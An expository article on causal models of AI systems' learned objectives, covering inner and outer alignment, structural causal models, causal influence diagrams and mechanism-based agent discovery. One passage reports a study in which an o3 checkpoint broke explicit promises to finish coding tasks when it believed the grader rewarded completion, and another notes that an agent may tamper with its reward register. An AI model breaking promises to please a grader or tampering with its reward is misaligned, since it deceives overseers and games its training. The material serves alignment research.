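# Causal models of learned objectives in AI systems

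## Learned objectives and causal models: the background

A causal model of a learned objective is a diagram, usually with equations attached, that represents what a trained AI system acts to bring about and how that aim shapes its actions. Such models are needed because developers do not write a neural network's behaviour by hand. They choose a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs score well. Knowing the score is not enough to know what the trained network pursues, if anything, so developers have to infer this from its behaviour or internal workings.

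### Three objectives that can come apart

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example of the problem. An agent learns to navigate mazes and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in the training mazes happens to be red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things therefore earn the same reward, and no one could tell them apart from the training record. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the two agents would go to different places.

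Suppose the designers in this example rewarded the agent for reaching doors only because they wanted it to get out, and every door in the training mazes led out. They then test it in new mazes, each with a blue exit door, a blue cupboard door and a red bucket. Only reaching the exit satisfies the *intended objective*, which is what the designers want. Reaching either door fully satisfies the *training objective*, the reward or loss the algorithm used to adjust the parameters. If the agent consistently goes to the bucket, its *learned objective*, the one that best explains what the trained system does, is to reach red things. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of matching the training objective to the designers' intent "outer alignment", and the task of matching the network's own objective to the training objective "inner alignment". Achieving outer alignment does not ensure inner alignment,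 because once training has stopped, the reward plays no part in computing the agent's actions.

Their paper also distinguishes two notions close to "learned objective". The mesa-objective is the criterion that a network uses internally when it searches through possible outputs or plans. The behavioural objective is the one that the network's behaviour appears to optimise, or more formally the one that a perfect method for inferring reward from behaviour would recover. A network that runs no internal search has no mesa-objective, but it still has a behavioural one. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, because a reward of 1 for doing what the bottle cap does and 0 otherwise fits its behaviour perfectly. We therefore learn nothing about a system from the bare fact that some objective fits its behaviour.

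The same ambiguity arises in large language models. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does what the grader (the automated process that scores outputs) rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believed about the grader. They studied checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy further on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents in which these preferences were swapped. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and completing a coding task. A late checkpoint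 broke the promise 87% of the time when trained to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when trained to believe that it rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model's honesty had therefore come to depend much more, during the original training run, on what it believed the grader rewarded.

### Policies, rewards and utilities

A *policy* is a function from what a system observes to what it does, or to probabilities over what it might do. A language model is a policy in this sense. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) writes it as $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, and the policy produces a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. A *reward* $r(x,y)$ is the number that training assigns to that response, and a standard training objective is to choose the parameters that make the average reward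 as high as possible:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is the prompt distribution. A *utility function* also assigns numbers to outcomes, but a programmer need not have written it; it can be an observer's hypothesis about what a system favours. *Expected utility* is the average of those numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability under a given policy.

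Tasks that run over many steps are usually modelled as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the system is in a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a shop's inventory. The state is whether the stock is full, the action is whether to reorder, and the reward is the day's profit. The goal is to maximise the expected discounted sum $\mathbb{E}[\sum_i \gamma^{i-1} Y_i]$, where $Y_i$ is the profit on day $i$ and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later profits count for less. A manager who averages a profit of 0.1 a day with $\gamma = 0.9$ has a discounted total of $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$.

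### Causal graphs and structural causal models

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct causal influence. In *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) say that a variable A causes another variable B if an outside change to A would also change B. They call A a *direct* cause of B, relative to a chosen set of variables, if this remains true when all the other variables in the set are held fixed.

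A *structural causal model* (SCM) adds equations to the graph. It has ordinary variables $V_i$, unobserved noise variables $U$, a probability distribution over the noise, and for each ordinary variable a function that gives its value from its direct causes and its noise: $v_i := f_i(pa_i, u_i)$. All the randomness comes from the noise, so once the noise values are set, the equations determine the ordinary variables.

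Hammond, Everitt and colleagues illustrate this in *Causality* with the example of Mr Jones and his lawn. A slightly adapted version has three variables, each 0 or 1: rain ($R$), sprinkler ($S$) and green grass ($G$).

$$R := U_R, \qquad S := 1 - R, \qquad G := \max(R, S)$$

The noise variable $U_R$ equals 1 with probability 0.3. Mr Jones runs the sprinkler exactly when it does not rain, and the grass is green if it gets water from either source. (The sprinkler and the grass could have noise of their own, for days when Mr Jones forgets or a mole gets at the turf. Leaving it out keeps the arithmetic short.)

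If someone sees that the sprinkler is off, it must be raining, so the grass is certainly green and $P(G=1 \mid S=0) = 1$. Suppose instead that someone turns the sprinkler off and keeps it off. This is a *hard intervention*, written $do(S=0)$. It replaces the equation $S := 1-R$ with the constant 0, which removes the arrow from rain to sprinkler. Rain still has probability 0.3, so $P(G=1 \mid do(S=0)) = 0.3$. A *soft intervention* gives the variable another equation instead of a constant. For example, if Mr Jones fits a timer that runs the sprinkler on a random half of all days, whatever the weather, the grass is green with probability $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$.

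A *counterfactual* concerns what would have happened on a particular day had something been different. For example, if the sprinkler was on and the grass was green, would the grass still have been green with the sprinkler off? The first step in the calculation is to update the noise using the evidence. A running sprinkler means no rain, so $U_R = 0$. The second step is to replace the sprinkler's equation with $S := 0$, and the third is to recompute the grass, which gives $G = 0$. The grass would not have been green. The intervention alone gave a probability of 0.3 because it allowed for rain, which the evidence rules out for that day.

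In this model, the grass is green every day, so a record of the sprinkler and the grass shows no association between them, even though the grass would get no water on seven days out of ten without the sprinkler. This matters for studying goals because the better a system is at holding an outcome steady, the less the correlations in records of its normal operation reveal about its influence on that outcome.

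Records can also make the worse option look better. In a clinic that Bareinboim and colleagues describe, patients' ages are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and doctors give an old treatment to patients above 0.8 and a new one to everybody else. Patients under 0.4 recover on the old treatment, but only those under $0.4 - \Delta$ recover on the new one, so the new treatment is worse. If $\Delta = 0.2$, the clinic's files show a recovery rate of 0% on the old treatment and 25% on the new one, because only the oldest patients got the old one. If everyone got the same treatment, the rate would be 40% on the old one and 20% on the new one.

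A rule called *d-separation* uses the graph alone, without any equations, to settle some questions about which variables can carry information about others. *Probabilistic Causal Models*, from Poole and Mackworth's textbook, gives a larger lawn example: the season affects both rain and sprinkler, either of them can wet the grass, and wet grass wets one's shoes. Knowing whether it rained helps you predict whether the shoes are wet, but not once you know whether the grass is wet. Rain and sprinkler are related through the season, and knowing the season removes that connection. Learning about a common effect can instead create a connection. Within a given season, rain and sprinkler are unrelated until you learn that the grass is wet, and then finding that the sprinkler was off makes rain more likely. Two variables are d-separated, given what you know, when every path between them is blocked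 in one of these ways, and they are then statistically independent. Variables that are not d-separated can also be independent, as Mr Jones's sprinkler and grass are, even though an arrow runs directly from one to the other.

All this assumes that someone can carry out the intervention. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, point out that the *do* operation is mathematical, so a causal model makes no testable prediction about real actions until someone specifies which actions count as which interventions. This is easy for a sprinkler, where the action is turning the tap, but it is a research problem for a language model's belief about its grader. Højmark and colleagues trained the model further on documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because the model might disbelieve the statement or recognise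 a test. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed promise-breaking well below its starting rate, and the team suspects that the documents made honesty more salient in general. The intervention therefore changed more than the variable it targeted, but the comparison between the two copies is still informative because both were trained on documents about honesty.

### Why causal language suits goals

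To say that a system has a goal is to make a causal claim. Everitt, Hammond and colleagues describe a goal-directed system as one whose goals drive its behaviour. A causal model can even give the goal its own equation. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) models simulated agents who walk to places on a map. An agent's preferences produce a desire for some category of place, that desire and the agent's beliefs about what is closed produce a destination, and the destination produces a path. Changing the preferences or beliefs in the model changes the path. But the researchers assumed those equations and trained their system on the agents' true mental states, which the simulator supplied. Nobody has a list of such states for an ordinary neural network, and whether the network has a goal to put in the graph is part of the question.

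The best-known answer to that question comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. As *Grokking the Intentional Stance* explains, Dennett compares several strategies for predicting what a system will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics, and works well for a rock sliding down a slope. The design stance relies on what a thing is built to do. The *intentional stance* ascribes beliefs and desires to the system and predicts that it will act to satisfy those desires, given those beliefs. For Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is just to be a system whose behavior this last strategy reliably predicts. Beliefs and desires both matter, as Levine (2026) shows with a delivery drone in *Math for AI safety*. The same drone can carry a pizza or a bomb, and even one with the goal of delivering pizza is dangerous if its map mislabels a highway as the customer's address. Levine finds the stance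 increasingly useful for AI agents. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) goes further and takes its usefulness as good evidence that these systems really are intentional agents.

In a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised an objection. People who worry about AI risk expect a deployed system to do something new and harmful, and they explain this by saying that it will be pursuing the wrong goal. But if "pursuing a goal" only means "predictable by ascribing a goal", this doesn't explain why the system is predictable in that way. The objection matters in the red-door maze, where "heads for doors" and "heads for red things" both predict the training behaviour without error.

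Causal accounts consider both whether ascribing a goal to a system predicts its behaviour and what the system would do if its actions had other effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a rock and a firm. The rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, so ascribing to it the goal of stopping the water predicts its behaviour perfectly. The firm sets the price of its product to maximise profit, and ascribing that goal predicts its behaviour too. If the pipe were widened, the rock would stay as it was and the water would run past. But if the firm knew that its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would change the price, because its choice depends on the consequences.

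A defender of Dennett could reply that a good predictive strategy should also cover the wider pipe, and that the rock fails there. Kenton and colleagues leave room for this reply, since they allow that their proposal may elaborate on the intentional stance rather than compete with it. On that reading, the disagreement is small. The causal version also specifies which hypothetical cases to check, which turns a philosophical criterion into an experiment.

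An ordinary SCM cannot fully describe the experiment. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues observe that Mr Jones would probably stop watering if his grass did not need it. In the model above, switching to such grass is a hard intervention that replaces the equation for $G$ with the constant 1. The sprinkler's equation remains $S := 1-R$, so in the model Mr Jones still waters whenever it does not rain. Compagno and Zennaro (2026) describe a more general form of this problem in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*. Smoking causes both pleasure and tar in the lungs, but a standard SCM cannot represent that a person smokes for the pleasure and not for the tar. Adding an "intention" variable that responds to an effect and causes the action creates a loop in the graph, which standard SCMs exclude. Compagno and Zennaro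 conclude that intentions should not be causal variables, and define a new kind of intervention for them. Kenton and colleagues instead add variables that represent the equations themselves. Mr Jones's policy can then depend on how grass responds to water, while the graph of rain, sprinkler and grass stays free of loops.

That approach draws on two older traditions, influence diagrams and SCMs. Howard and Matheson's influence diagrams, which date from 1984, put decisions and utilities into a graph alongside chance events, and Koller and Milch extended them to several agents in 2003. The standard source for SCMs is Judea Pearl's book on causality, published in 2000 with a second edition in 2009. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) combined the two traditions for AI safety, using diagrams in which every arrow has a causal meaning. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt,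 Carey and colleagues, 2021) and *Discovering Agents* (2022) followed. More recently, *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) builds on the same family of models and remarks that economists have been slow to take up Pearl's methods.

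## Decisions, information and utilities in causal influence diagrams

In the lawn model, the sprinkler had a fixed equation, $S := 1-R$, so Mr Jones had nothing to decide. A causal influence diagram (CID) leaves the decision open. It is a causal graph without loops, with three kinds of variable. *Chance variables* describe the situation, *decision variables* are set by an agent, and *utility variables* are numbers whose sum the agent tries to maximise. Modellers usually draw them as circles, squares and diamonds. An arrow into a chance or utility variable represents causal influence, as before. An arrow from a variable into a decision is an *information link*, which means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. The agent can base its decision only on variables linked in this way.

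The sprinkler is Mr Jones's decision. He looks out of the window before deciding, so an information link runs from rain to sprinkler. Suppose green grass adds 1 to his utility and running the sprinkler subtracts 0.2, so that $U := G - 0.2\,S$.

The graph alone shows which variables depend on which, but not how. Everitt and colleagues supply the rest with a *structural causal influence model* (SCIM, pronounced "skim"). It consists of a CID, a noise variable for each variable in it, a probability distribution over the noise, and an equation for every variable except the decisions. The agent fills the gap with a policy $\pi$, which can use the decision's noise variable to randomise. Every variable then has an equation, so the SCIM has become an ordinary SCM, written $\mathcal{M}_\pi$, and interventions and counterfactuals work in the usual way. An optimal policy is one that maximises the expected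 total utility $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum U]$. (Some writers use "CID" for the whole package. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, a CID together with a policy fixes a joint probability distribution over all the variables, which a bare graph could not do.)

Mr Jones has four deterministic policies. If it rains on 30% of days, his expected utility is 0.8 if he always waters, 0.3 if he never waters, 0.24 if he waters only in the rain, and 0.86 if he waters only on dry days. The best policy is therefore his old rule of watering only on dry days. If he could not see the weather, the diagram would lose the information link from the weather to his decision, and his highest possible expected utility would be 0.8. If the grass needed no water, the best policy would be never to water, which his fixed equation did not allow.

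### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues use an even smaller example. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and decides to go left or right ($D$). The floor is icy, so its position $X$ matches its decision with probability $p = 0.75$, and otherwise the mouse slips to the opposite side. Cheese is in the right square with probability $q = 0.9$ and in the left square otherwise. The mouse's utility $U$ is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not. The diagram is $D \to X \to U$, with no information links, so the mouse decides without seeing the cheese.

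A mouse that chooses right can succeed in two ways. It can land on the right when the cheese is there, or slip to the left when the cheese is on the left:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{right}] = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{left}] = (1-p)q + p(1-q) = 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30$$

With $q = 0.1$ the two numbers swap, and left becomes the better choice. In general, right beats left by $(2p-1)(2q-1)$. Right is therefore better when $p$ and $q$ are both above or both below one half, and the choice makes no difference if either equals one half.

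The effect of moving the cheese depends on whether the mouse has already settled on a policy. If someone moves it beforehand and the mouse finds out, the mouse goes left and succeeds with probability 0.70. If someone moves it afterwards, the mouse still goes right and succeeds with probability 0.30. Kenton and colleagues call these pre-policy and post-policy interventions. A SCIM can handle both, because the policy can be set after the change or before it, but the graph does not show what the policy depends on, so Kenton and colleagues use mechanism variables to show this.

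The graph also has no variable for the cheese's location, which is part of the noise of $U$. To model a mouse that can smell the cheese, we have to add the location as a chance variable $C$, with a causal arrow to $U$ and an information link to $D$. The mouse then heads for the cheese wherever it is, and gets it with probability 0.75.

### Decisions over several steps

The same notation covers Markov decision processes. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, give each step its own state, action and reward. With dashed arrows for information links, a process with one action looks like this:

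$$S_1 \dashrightarrow A_1, \qquad S_1 \to S_2 \leftarrow A_1, \qquad S_1 \to R_1, \qquad S_2 \to R_2$$

A second action adds:

$$S_2 \dashrightarrow A_2, \qquad S_2 \to S_3 \leftarrow A_2, \qquad S_3 \to R_3$$

In the shop example, these arrows make profit depend on the stock alone, so if placing an order costs money, the diagram also needs an arrow from $A_1$ to $R_1$. Without it, no path leads from any action to $R_1$, and no policy can affect the first day's profit. The first action can affect $R_3$, but only through its effect on later stock. The second action has no information link from $S_1$ because the agent knows how the process works and learns everything useful by observing $S_2$.

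If an agent does not know how the process works, past states and rewards are evidence about it. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues therefore add chance variables for the unknown parameters, and information links from earlier states and rewards to later actions. These links give some utility variables outgoing arrows, which the definition in *Agent Incentives* rules out. One way to keep the links and satisfy the definition is to split each reward into a chance variable for the signal the agent observes and a utility variable that takes its value from the signal. The split also reflects a real distinction, since a reward signal and a utility can differ in a trained system.

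### What the utility variable stands for

Definitions of the utility variable vary. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses it to represent the agent's optimisation objective, whereas Levine describes it as what the agent is scored on. These are the same thing for a program that works out the expected score of each plan and picks the highest, but they may differ for a trained network.

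Everitt, Kumar and colleagues call the agent's utility after training "a kind of fiction", because no reward signals arrive then. They keep it because, they argue, the agent still acts as if it were optimising its training reward, which is Dennett's intentional stance. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) also makes this connection, matching causal graphs to the physical stance and influence diagrams to the intentional stance.

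But "acts as if it optimises the training reward" is an empirical claim that can be false. Suppose engineers train a robot mouse with a reward for cheese, always with $p = 0.75$ and $q = 0.9$, and the trained mouse goes right. It may be pursuing either the cheese or the right-hand square. Both hypotheses share the same environment, which consists of a decision $D$, a position $X$ and a cheese location $C$ that the mouse cannot see. A cheese-seeker's utility depends on position and cheese location ($X \to U \leftarrow C$), while a place-seeker's depends only on position ($X \to U$). The two diagrams differ by a single arrow, and their expected utilities are as follows.

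| Situation | Cheese-seeker: right / left | Place-seeker: right / left |
|---|---|---|
| As in training ($p=0.75$, $q=0.9$) | **0.70** / 0.30 | **0.75** / 0.25 |
| Ice reverses most moves ($p=0.25$, $q=0.9$) | 0.30 / **0.70** | 0.25 / **0.75** |
| Cheese usually on the left ($p=0.75$, $q=0.1$) | 0.30 / **0.70** | **0.75** / 0.25 |

Changing the ice affects the mouse's behaviour but does not separate the hypotheses. Moving the cheese does, provided the mouse knows about the move. Otherwise, the mouse would go right under either hypothesis.

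The mouse might also want both the cheese and the right-hand square. Let the cheese be worth 1 to it and the square $w$. With the cheese usually on the left, going right is worth $0.30 + 0.75w$ and going left $0.70 + 0.25w$, so the mouse goes right only if $w$ is more than 0.8. Seeing it go left would therefore rule out values of $w$ above 0.8, but not smaller ones.

The utility variable can thus stand for the training reward, the learned objective, or an observer's hypothesis about the learned objective. If it stands for the training reward, the arrow from $C$ to $U$ is correct because the engineers wrote the reward that way, and the diagram describes their scoring rule. If it stands for the learned objective, the arrow is correct only if it helps to explain what the trained mouse does, which nobody can check by reading the reward code. Until someone has run the right test, any claim about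 the learned objective is an observer's hypothesis. This includes a diagram of a trained network that uses the training reward as the utility variable, even if the people who wrote the reward drew the diagram.

The modeller's choice of variables also affects which ones count as utilities. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a model omits the true utility variable, their procedure will label that variable's parents as utilities instead. For example, an observer who recorded the mouse's decisions and positions but left out the cheese would conclude that the mouse values its position.

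### The agent's model and the world

So far the mouse has known the true odds. A CID can describe the world or the agent's beliefs about it, and the two may differ. People who build causal models often intend them to describe the world. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) treats such a model as representing objective features of the world, so that for any choice of variables there is a correct set of equations, which interventions can test, at least in principle. In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a true causal model generates events in each period, while the agent has only probabilistic beliefs about that model and updates them by intervening and observing the results. The agent's utility, however, depends on what actually happens.

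In the safety literature, one diagram usually represents both the actual set-up and the agent's beliefs about it. This relies on an assumption that Everitt, Kumar and colleagues make explicit, that a CID models an agent that "knows" the set-up it faces, because its designers built it for that set-up or because earlier training prepared it.

Suppose the mouse believes that $q = 0.9$ when in fact $q = 0.1$. We need the SCIM with the believed value to predict its behaviour, and the best policy in that model is to go right. We then need to put this policy into the SCIM with the true value to predict how the mouse fares. It gets the cheese 30% of the time, although it expects 70%. An observer with only the second model sees a mouse that keeps going away from the cheese, and could easily conclude that it prefers the right-hand square. Information links don't show whether a false belief or a different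 goal causes this behaviour, because they represent what the agent observes but not what it infers.

### Utility as a variable or as a function

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) raises a more basic objection to putting utility in a causal graph at all. It describes two agents, one that wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and one that wants as few as possible. If $B$ is the number of bicycles, a CID would have two utility variables, say $U_1 := B$ and $U_2 := -B$. But for the first agent, having many bicycles is what a good outcome consists of, so the bicycles do not *cause* its utility to be high in the way that rain causes grass to be wet.

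This causes trouble when someone intervenes. If there are three bicycles, the intervention $do(U_1 = 5)$ leaves $B$ at 3 and $U_2$ at $-3$, so the first agent's outcome is as good as if there were five bicycles, while the second's is as good as if there were three. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald would also require a real action that counts as this intervention, and it is hard to think of one. The two variables also violate Kenton and colleagues' own recommendation that no value of one variable should logically exclude a value of another.

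Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond respond by removing utility from the graph. They define it as a function $\mathcal{U}$ from the values of the ordinary variables to a number, and an agent is rational in the standard sense if its policy maximises $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}(V)]$. For the mouse, $\mathcal{U}$ is 1 when $X$ and $C$ agree and 0 otherwise, and every number calculated above stays the same. The change does not make utility easier to identify. A constant function makes every policy optimal, so anything counts as an agent with a constant utility. They therefore reserve "non-trivial" for agents whose behaviour varies with their surroundings.

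Satisfaction is a physical state, in a brain or a memory register, and bicycles can cause it, so it is a chance variable rather than a utility variable. The agent might care about this state or about bicycles, and an agent that cares about the register has a reason to tamper with it.

In practice, the two notations are often equivalent. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* notes a common convention that utility variables have no children and are deterministic functions of their parents. Under that convention, the diamond simply represents a function, which causes no problems unless someone intervenes on the diamond. The original mouse diagram does not follow the convention, because its $U$ contains the chance location of the cheese. Moving the cheese and changing what the mouse wants would therefore both change the equation for $U$. Making $C$ a separate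 variable keeps these two changes distinct, which is necessary for studying learned objectives.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond add utility back into the model when they want to change preferences. They simulate five countries whose citizens vote on pollution levels, and they include an explicit variable for the citizens' utilities so that they can model taxes or advocacy that alter how much pollution individual citizens want.

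### Building utilities and models from parts

A utility function over many variables is unwieldy because it has to assign a number to every combination of their values, and twenty yes-or-no variables have more than a million combinations. CIDs avoid this by adding up a few utility variables, each with a few parents. Modellers often choose this form for convenience, but Vassend (2026) argues in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* that causal structure can justify it.

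Vassend starts from the value that $x$ adds when $y$ is already in place, $u(x \mid y) = u(x,y) - u(y)$, and proposes that once a variable's direct effects are held fixed, only its own causes can change the value it adds. For example, an antibiotic may relieve a patient's symptoms but may also cause an adverse reaction, for which the patient has a risk factor. If we already know whether the symptoms eased and whether the patient reacted badly, the risk factor makes no further difference to the value of having given the drug. The condition holds only if the graph includes every shared effect of its variables. If the modeller leaves out the adverse reaction, the risk factor matters again, and nothing in the graph explains why.

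Total utility then splits into one term per variable, where $\mathrm{Ch}(X_i)$ stands for the direct effects of $X_i$:

$$u(X_1, \dots, X_n) = \sum_i u\big(X_i \mid \mathrm{Ch}(X_i)\big)$$

The sum of rewards in a Markov decision process is the special case in which the states form a chain and each state's term does not depend on the next state. The formula also shows how to draw the diagram, with one utility variable for each variable that the agent values for its own sake and arrows to it from that variable and its direct effects. In the mouse example, let *eating* be a variable with position and cheese location as its causes. A mouse that only wants cheese gets one utility variable, with an arrow from eating. A mouse that also likes the right-hand square gets a second, with arrows from position and eating, since it might like that square only when it has eaten.

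This is a theory of how preferences ought to fit causal knowledge, and Vassend's main argument for it uses premises from causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by their effects. Training is not guaranteed to produce preferences that satisfy the theory's condition. Vassend suggests using the condition in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, because many different rewards always fit the same behaviour. The condition would rule out some of these candidates, but it could rule out the correct one if the network's preferences violate it.

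We can also build decision problems from smaller models. In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, Benthall and Lujan extend the SCIM with limits on what the agent may choose, such as a budget, and with open inputs that have no equation or probability distribution of their own. One model's outputs can then supply another's inputs. For example, if someone decides how much to spend this year and next, this year's savings are the "bridge" between the models of the two years. We can solve next year's problem for each possible level of savings, then use the answers to solve this year's. With 1,000 possible policies in each year and ten levels of savings, this takes about 11,000 evaluations instead of a million.

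The shortcut works if the bridge provides no further information about next year's utility once we know next year's decision and what the person knows when making it. This condition fails if people get used to a standard of living, because this year's spending then directly affects next year's satisfaction. The remedy is to include both savings and past spending in the bridge, and to let the person take both into account.

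A *structural causal decision process* repeats such a model over time. It adds a discount variable, which can change, and a rule for which of one period's variables become the next period's inputs. Its main novelty is that it treats memory as a variable, which the modeller can leave out, restrict or assign a cost to. The usual way to solve a partially observed Markov decision process instead assumes that the agent keeps a running summary of everything it has seen. In one example, a consumer cannot tell lasting changes in income from temporary ones, and chooses how accurately to remember past income. Halving the noise in memory doubles its cost. Benthall and Lujan state that a partially observed Markov decision process cannot represent this problem. An observer who left the cost of memory out of the model would see the consumer's forgetfulness as a mistake, or as a sign of some other preference.

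## Agents as systems whose policy responds to its consequences

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The mouse on ice counts as an agent if it would start going left on learning that the cheese had moved, or that the ice now reversed most of its steps. Testing this requires a graph that can show the way the world responds to actions as a cause of the policy. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduced such graphs for situations with several decision-makers. Kenton and colleagues removed the labels for decisions and utilities from these graphs so that they could infer the labels from experiments instead.

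### Mechanism variables

In a *mechanised causal graph*, every ordinary variable has one extra parent, its *mechanism variable*, which fixes how it depends on its other parents. The ordinary variables are then called *object-level* variables. A tilde marks a mechanism, so for the mouse $\tilde{X}$ is the ice (the probability $p$ that the mouse lands where it meant to), $\tilde{U}$ is the cheese distribution (the probability $q$ that the cheese is on the right), and $\tilde{D}$ is the mouse's policy. An arrow between two mechanisms is a *mechanism edge*. It means that changing one mechanism can change the other while everything else stays fixed. The full graph for the mouse is:

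$$D \to X \to U, \qquad \tilde{D} \to D, \quad \tilde{X} \to X, \quad \tilde{U} \to U, \qquad \tilde{X} \to \tilde{D} \leftarrow \tilde{U}$$

The model of Mr Jones's garden has a mechanism edge from the grass to his watering policy. It can therefore represent him giving up watering when he gets grass that doesn't need it, which a fixed equation for his watering could not do.

These edges seem to run backwards in time, since the mouse chooses before it slips. The puzzle disappears if the mouse faces the same situation many times and learns from earlier rounds. A mechanism intervention is then a change that lasts through all the rounds, so the mouse can adapt to it. An object-level intervention is a change in a single round after the mouse has finished learning. (These are the pre-policy and post-policy interventions of the previous section.)

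Kenton and colleagues derive a mechanism edge this way for a learner that repeatedly picks a lever $X$ on a gambling machine and receives a payout $U$. Its policy in round two, $\tilde{X}^2$, depends on the payout in round one, $U^1$, which depends on the machine's odds in that round, $\tilde{U}^1$. That gives an ordinary forward chain, $\tilde{U}^1 \to U^1 \to \tilde{X}^2$. If we leave the first round's lever and payout out of the graph and merge the two rounds' odds into one variable and their policies into another, the chain becomes the mechanism edge $\tilde{U} \to \tilde{X}$.

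The object-level graph has no loops, but the mechanisms may form them, because two agents can each respond to the other's policy. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, a worker decides whether to go to university and a firm decides whom to hire. If half of all workers are hard-working, there are three kinds of equilibrium (pairs of policies that neither side could improve on by changing only its own), and the worker's expected utility in them is 5, 4 or 3.5. An observer who sees the worker go to university can rule out the equilibrium in which no worker goes, which leaves 4 or 3.5. An observer who learns that the worker's policy is *always* to go can also rule out 4. A question about a system of agents can therefore have several correct answers, and knowing an agent's policy can rule out more of them than seeing a single action.

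### Terminal edges

The mouse adapts to changes in both the ice and the cheese, but it values only the cheese. To show this in the graph, the experimenter has to stop a variable from having its usual effects. A *structural mechanism intervention* on a variable $V$ sets its mechanism to some $\tilde{v}$ that makes $V$ ignore its object-level parents:

$$P(V \mid \mathrm{Pa}^V, do(\tilde{V} = \tilde{v})) = P(V \mid do(\tilde{V} = \tilde{v}))$$

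For example, someone might give the mouse cheese in half of all rounds, wherever the mouse is standing. The mouse can learn about this change because it is a change to a mechanism.

A mechanism edge $\tilde{W} \to \tilde{V}$ is *terminal* if it satisfies two conditions:

- $\tilde{V}$ still responds to $\tilde{W}$ when structural interventions stop $W$ from affecting its children. The response is then not just for the sake of something further downstream.
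- $\tilde{V}$ no longer responds to $\tilde{W}$ when structural interventions stop $V$ from affecting *its* children. The response therefore depends on what $V$ can bring about.

The mouse starts with $p = 0.75$ and $q = 0.9$ and goes right. If $q$ falls to 0.1, it goes left, so there is an edge from the cheese to the policy. If $p$ falls to 0.25 instead, it also goes left, so there is an edge from the ice to the policy. If the mouse gets cheese wherever it stands, the link from position to cheese is cut, and changing the ice no longer changes the policy, so the ice edge is not terminal.

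The cheese edge meets the first condition because $U$ has no children to cut off. To check the second, suppose a conveyor belt carries the mouse to one square or the other regardless of what it chooses. Moving the cheese then doesn't change the mouse's policy, so the edge meets both conditions and is terminal. This makes $D$ the decision and $U$ the utility. Position is only instrumental, so it is a chance variable.

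The place-seeking mouse from the previous section, which wants to be in the right-hand square, gives different results:

| Change that the mouse can learn about | Cheese-seeker | Place-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually on the left | Switches to left | Stays with right |
| Ice reverses most moves | Switches to left | Switches to left |
| Ice reverses most moves, but cheese no longer depends on position | No response | Switches to left |
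| Cheese or belt odds change, but the belt ignores the mouse's choice | No response | No response |

For the place-seeker, the ice edge is terminal and there is no cheese edge, so position becomes the utility. The experiment therefore distinguishes two objectives that produce the same behaviour in training, but only if the mouse can adapt to each change without coming to value something else. This is hard to guarantee for a trained network.

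### From experiments to a diagram

The discovery algorithm tests one pair of variables at a time. To find out whether $W$ directly causes $V$, the experimenter intervenes to hold every variable except $W$ and $V$ fixed, changes $W$ by intervention, and checks whether the distribution of $V$ changes. If it does for at least one setting of the other variables, the algorithm draws an arrow from $W$ to $V$. Kenton and colleagues call this *leave-one-out* causal discovery because the experimenter sets every variable except $V$.

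The mouse example has three object-level variables and three mechanisms, which makes 30 ordered pairs. The amount of computation grows quickly with the size of the model. With ten object-level variables, ten mechanisms and two settings for each, there are 380 pairs and $2^{18}$ settings of the remaining variables for each pair, or about 100 million cases. Faster algorithms exist, but they require further assumptions.

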